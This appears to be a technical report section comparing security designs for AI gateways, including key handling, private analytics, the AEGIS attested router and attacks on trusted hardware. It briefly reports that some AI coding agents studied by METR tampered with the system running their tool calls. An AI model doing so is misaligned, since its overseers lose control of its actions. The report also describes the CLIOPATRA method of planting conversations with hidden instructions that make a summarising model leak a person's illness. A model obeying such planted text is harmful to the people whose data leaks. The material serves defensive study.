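An ordinary gateway holds the provider keys, a store of past prompts, live traffic in plaintext and the power to change its own rules. A company can protect each of these separately, and several of the measures need no new technology.

### Keys and separate gateways

A stolen provider key usually works from any computer until someone revokes it. Temporary credentials shorten that time because they expire on their own. The Claude apps gateway's session tokens last an hour by default, so a thief who copies one at a random moment has 30 minutes on average to use it. The big cloud platforms can issue temporary credentials to the gateway itself, but many model providers still sell access through keys that don't expire.

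Expiry helps most when a thief finds a credential late, for example in an old backup or debugging log. It does little against an intruder who stays on the gateway and copies each new token, or against automated thieves, who have tried cloud credentials from decoys within ten seconds.

Where the provider offers it, a company can also restrict a key to the gateway's network address. A thief then can't use the key elsewhere, just as the intruders in the Salesloft case couldn't use Okta's token. An intruder on the gateway itself can still use the key, so the company also needs a spending cap.

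Separate gateways for separate units limit how much one break-in exposes. In the earlier example of 20 key stores, losing n stores together does n¹·³ times as much damage as losing one. With a single gateway that has a 2% yearly chance of a breach, the expected yearly damage is 0.98 times that of losing one store (0.02 × 49). With four gateways of five stores each, and the same 2% chance for each gateway, it falls to 0.65 (4 × 0.02 × 8.1). Splitting reduces the expected damage as long as each smaller gateway's chance of a breach stays below about 3%. But if all four run the same unpatched software, an attacker may get into all of them on the same day, in which case splitting wouldn't reduce the damage.

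### Changes that one administrator can't make or hide

An administrator, or anyone who steals the administrator's password, can turn on prompt storage or send traffic to a new address. Requiring a second person to approve such changes helps only if an intruder can't act as both people. In LiteLLM's October compromise, the intruder used stolen tokens to act as two engineers. Approval should therefore require something that can't be copied from a server, such as a physical security key, and no single account should be able to turn off the two-person rule.

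Only a few changes should need a second approval, such as new destinations, new administrators, weaker filters and prompt storage. If every new developer's credential needs one too, people will soon approve requests without reading them.

The company also needs a change log that the administrator can't edit undetected. One method puts a hash of each entry into the next one, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. An administrator could still recompute those hashes, so someone else must hold a recent hash, or the gateway must copy its entries to an account its administrators can't access. An intruder may stop the copying, so a gap in the entries should set off an alarm.

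A program outside the gateway can check each night whether the gateway's current settings match the approved changes. Vodafone's auditors in Greece had no list of authorised wiretaps to compare with the active ones.

### Logs that hold less, or that the operator can't open

For many purposes, a gateway needs to record only the user, model, host, time and cost. If it stores prompts, it can remove passwords and personal data from the stored copy and forward the original unchanged. Forwarding the original avoids the errors that Anthropic warns about when a gateway rewrites requests.

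A company that deletes every prompt can't tell which secrets a breached model host received. Instead of keeping prompts, the gateway can store a keyed hash of each secret it recognises, along with the name of the host that received it. After a breach, the company computes the same hash for its current passwords and replaces any that match the entries for that host. It should store the hashing key separately from the hashes, since a thief with both could test guesses at weak passwords. Secrets that the gateway failed to recognise will be missing from the record.

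A company that wants to keep whole prompts can encrypt them with a public key, which can't decrypt them. Two people outside the gateway team can hold the matching private key. An intruder on the gateway can then read only the prompts that arrive during the break-in, as with zero retention, while investigators can still recover older ones. But a court can order the company to decrypt the stored prompts.

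*Auditor in a box* proposes keeping the private key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. A model provider and its customer first sign a plan listing the questions the provider may ask about the customer's stored conversations. The provider encrypts each conversation when logging it. Later, a program in the TEE decrypts the logs, uses an openly available model to answer the permitted questions, and releases only the agreed output, which can be a single yes or no.

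The proposal should limit the number of questions as well as restricting each answer to one bit, because 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one conversation among a million. Because the model is open, someone can also practise on a copy until they find text that misleads it. The proposal's public demonstration is an early prototype in which anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data.

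### Reporting only totals and patterns

A manager can learn what staff use AI for without reading their prompts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this for its chatbot, Claude. One model writes a note on the subject of each conversation, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar notes and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information.

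Clio put 94% of nearly 20,000 invented conversations into the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Anthropic found no private data in the final summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, a pattern that is hard to see in any single conversation.

These protections have no mathematical guarantee, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found a way around them. If the system discards any group with fewer than 50 conversations, an attacker who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom can plant 49 conversations that mention those details, with hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the person's illness. The system then releases a summary only if the person's real conversation joins the group and brings it to 50.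 On a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations, the attack revealed the illness in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the researchers added more conversations from other people.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In August, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) announced that three outside research groups had used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations each, seeing only the combined results. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results and failed. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) calls planted conversations possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance and the conversations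 would have to be picked in a random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a researcher on the study, or a friend of one, might know the question and dates.

Random sampling protects people well on a service as large as Claude, because an attack works only if the sample also includes the target's conversation. But a company may well summarise every prompt that passes through its gateway, and colleagues often know one another's age and health problems. Company sign-in does make it hard for one employee to pose as several people. The company should therefore set a minimum number of people for each group, as well as a minimum number of conversations.

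Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. A common method is to add random noise to each total. If each person can change a total by at most one, the noise has an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 and a total is off by ten people on average, which hardly matters in a company of 5,000 but makes the figure useless for a team of 12.

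*Urania* (2025) applies this guarantee to summaries of chatbot use by extracting keywords and releasing noisy counts. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that uses a model inside a TEE to sort transcripts into categories and releases only noisy totals. The guarantee covers the totals whatever question the model answers, so a question designed to single out one user wouldn't work.

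The same protection rules out many investigations. A noisy total can show that about 40 people paste customer records into prompts, but not who they are. Anthropic also found that a badly worded question can lead to conversations being sorted into misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the originals.

### AEGIS, a router that its operator can't read

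All these measures leave live traffic readable at the gateway. AEGIS, the router that Xie and colleagues built, handles plaintext only inside a trusted execution environment. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs a statement containing the hash. A customer on another computer can use this statement, called an attestation, to check exactly which program is running.

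Before using the router, the customer or the customer's coding agent reads the source code, builds the program from it and records its measurement. The customer also checks that the operator has entered the same version in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. This makes it much harder for the operator to give one customer a doctored program while giving others the genuine one.

Suppose a developer then asks an agent to fix the failing build. A small program on the developer's machine sends the router a one-time number and asks for an attestation. It checks the signature, the measurement and the number, and confirms that the attestation belongs to this encrypted connection. It sends the prompt only after these checks pass. Similar routers let customers check after the reply arrives, when a dishonest operator could already have read the prompt.

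The rest of the router runs on an ordinary server under the operator's control, which still handles sign-in, budgets and billing. For each request, this server chooses an account and gives the protected program a provider key and the name of a destination. It can't supply a web address, because the protected program contains a fixed list of addresses. The program passes on the prompt and the reply unchanged, and sends the server only figures such as the token count.

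Xie and colleagues first confirmed that four attacks worked on an ordinary router: rewriting a tool call, substituting a software package, making such changes only under chosen conditions, and copying secrets from prompts. AEGIS blocked all four. It also carried all 600 requests in a heavier-load test with three real providers.

AEGIS added 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, two of them from the protected area. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. Coding agents resend their conversations, so their later requests will be delayed more, but a model typically takes a second or more to answer.

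The trusted part has 851 lines of code, few enough for a customer to check. The researchers planted ten faults, each of which broke one of the design's rules. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. This is encouraging, but results from ten faults in a small test program are weak evidence that either tool would catch a fault that a skilled programmer had tried to hide.

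### What still leaks, and what AEGIS leaves out

The operator still sees the length and timing of requests and replies, the chosen account and provider, and the token count. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that Microsoft researchers tested 28 models and could recognise sensitive subjects from the size and timing of encrypted packets. A router's operator could do this more easily than someone tapping the network, because all the traffic passes through the operator's server and the operator can send its own prompts to learn the patterns. Padding every message to a standard size would hide its length, but AEGIS doesn't do this yet.

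AEGIS can't protect a customer from a dishonest provider, or from a model that writes a harmful tool call itself. It also leaves the provider keys on the ordinary server. An intruder there couldn't read the prompts but could steal the keys, which most known attackers of gateways have wanted. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting the keys so that only the protected program can use them, but haven't built this.

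Attestation doesn't show that the program is free of bugs. At NEAR AI, one flaw in the software that ran the model could have exposed even requests sent in confidential mode. AEGIS is only 851 lines long, which makes such a flaw less likely, but it depends on a shared toolkit and base system that somebody else has to check.

### Attacks on the hardware

AEGIS also assumes that the hardware's security protections work. Researchers have defeated these protections several times since 2025 on the Intel and AMD processors that many confidential services use.

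| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Access to the machine, to attach a device to its older DDR4 memory | Breaks the protection of memory in the TEE |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The same access to newer DDR5 memory, and control of the operating system | Steals secret keys, and on Intel processors allows forged attestations |
| TDXRay (2026) | Control of the host's software | Works out a user's prompt as a model in an Intel TEE splits it into tokens |
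| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host's software | Reads and changes protected memory on AMD processors, and forges attestations |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same location always produces the same scrambled text, so an attacker who watches the memory can recognise repeated values. The researchers did this with equipment costing less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. They extracted a key that Intel's processors use for attestation and could then sign a false statement about any program. They also passed Nvidia's check for confidential computing while running an AI program with no protection. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack".

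Intel and AMD don't plan to fix this on current processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's products aren't designed to resist such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Both companies had responded to Battering RAM in the same way, and its discoverers confirmed that a software update couldn't fix the problem, according to SecurityWeek.

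That position is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but many services advertise TEEs as a way to avoid trusting the operator, who may have physical access to the machine. A customer should therefore ask who has that access. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors on an approved list. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which none of the attacks in the table targeted. Its operator rents a machine in Amazon's data centre, so it can't attach anything to the memory, but the customer has to trust Amazon.

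The 2026 attacks are more worrying because they need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that Fabricked worked every time. *TDXRay* (2026) recovered prompts from a single recording of memory activity. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that programmers can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance for TEE software. A relay like AEGIS never splits prompts into tokens, so this attack matters more to model hosts.

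### A router that can't read can't inspect

An operator who can't read prompts can't search them for client lists or stop a harmful tool call. AEGIS still lets a company control who uses which provider and how much they spend, but it removes the content checks that many companies buy a gateway for.

The company can restore them by putting the inspection program inside the TEE. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built an agent that runs with its safety filter in a TEE and can prove to users that the filter ran. When the researchers changed one line of the filter, the check detected the mismatched measurement in all ten trials. Filtering and answering took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and each proof took another tenth of a second. The server cost about 18 times as much as a basic one, but still only about $1,700 a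 year.

The proof shows that the filter ran but doesn't show that its decisions were right. In the tests, the content filter caught 54% of unsafe material, and 41% of its alarms were false. It also ran on an outside service that the program reached through OpenRouter, so text left the TEE for inspection. That was acceptable for Jin and colleagues, who weren't trying to hide conversations from the agent's developer, but it would defeat the purpose of a confidential gateway.

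Moving the filter's model inside closes that gap but gives the customer much more to trust. By a broader count than the one that gave 851 lines, AEGIS has 1,236 lines of code and the nearest open alternative has 10,434, though the alternative also selects providers and handles payments in its TEE. A filter that uses a model adds billions of numerical settings that nobody can check by reading. It also has to split prompts into tokens, the step that the TDXRay attack observes. Because filters need frequent updates, customers would often have to check a new version or trust somebody else's signature on it.

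The company must then decide what may leave the TEE. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes a chat service that releases only a violation flag and the conversation's identifier, and keeps even the type of violation inside. This protects users from curious staff, but when most alerts are false, staff who see only the flag can't tell a thief from an innocent colleague. *Auditor in a box* suggests an appeal, in which the flagged person submits evidence to the TEE and only the new verdict comes out. A company could also let two people open the flagged passage together and log the access.

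Many companies could avoid the problem by inspecting traffic on their own gateway and then sending it to the model host through an attested router. Their security staff could read prompts, but the outside router's operator couldn't. The model host could still read them unless it also used a trusted execution environment (TEE). Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial service that uses one, with both the processor and the graphics chip that run the model inside the protected area.

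### Checks on the user's own device

Software on each laptop can inspect prompts before they are sent. The laptop already has the plaintext, so inspecting it there doesn't expose it to another system, and an attacker who breaks into one laptop gets one person's work. The company can still receive alerts or totals.

Google uses a similar approach on phones. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a method for measuring the performance of Android's SafetyCore, which supports checks for unwanted content, without collecting that content. Each phone sends one encrypted report. Google's servers can add the reports together without decrypting them, and small groups of phones help decrypt only the total, with noise added. The servers also run in a TEE, but researchers keep finding new flaws in such hardware, so the method uses encryption that protects individual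 reports even if the TEE fails.

Enforcement is harder on a laptop, where a developer with administrator rights can switch the software off. A coding agent may be able to do the same, since it runs commands with the developer's permissions. Some of the agents METR investigated had tampered with the system that ran their tool calls. The check also has no effect on a personal device the company doesn't manage.

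A gateway can help by accepting requests only from managed devices that report that the check is working, though someone who controls the laptop may be able to fake the report. The design still leaves a central target, because whoever controls the software's updates can reach every laptop at once, as CrowdStrike did by accident, or use the check to collect conversations, as the publisher of Urban VPN did.

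### The designs compared

The table assumes that a company uses each design on its own, although many of them work well together.

| Design | What the operator sees | What a breach yields | What oversight remains | Cost and maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gateway with full logs | All traffic and keys | Keys, live traffic and past prompts | Full | Cheap and widely used |
| Temporary, restricted keys and separate gateways | All traffic in each unit | One unit's traffic, and keys that expire or fail elsewhere | Full, but spread over several gateways | More servers to patch; available now |
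| Two-person changes and outside records | All traffic | The same data, but secret changes are harder | Full, and it covers administrators too | Slower changes; available now |
| Short, redacted logs | Live traffic and little history | Keys, live traffic and usage records | Live checks, but weaker investigations | Cheap; available now |
| Logs encrypted under a key the operator lacks | Live traffic; history only with approval | Keys, live traffic and unreadable history | Live checks and approved searches | Available now with an outside keyholder; a prototype with a TEE |
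| Aggregate reports | Totals and summaries | Little from the reports, but everything in any store of prompts behind them | Trends, but not who did what | About $49 per 100,000 conversations for Clio; in use at Anthropic and Google |
| Attested router (AEGIS) | Length, timing, account, provider and token counts | Provider keys and usage data, but no prompts unless the TEE fails | Access and budgets, but no content checks | About 6 milliseconds for a small request; research prototype |
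| Attested router with inspection inside | The same, plus agreed alerts | The same, with more code in which to find a flaw | Automatic content checks, but alerts are hard to review | 25–38% slower in one test of an agent; prototypes and early products |
| Checks on users' devices | Alerts or totals | One device's data, unless the attacker controls updates | Content checks on managed devices, if nobody bypasses them | Software to maintain on every device; in use on phones, less proven for coding agents |
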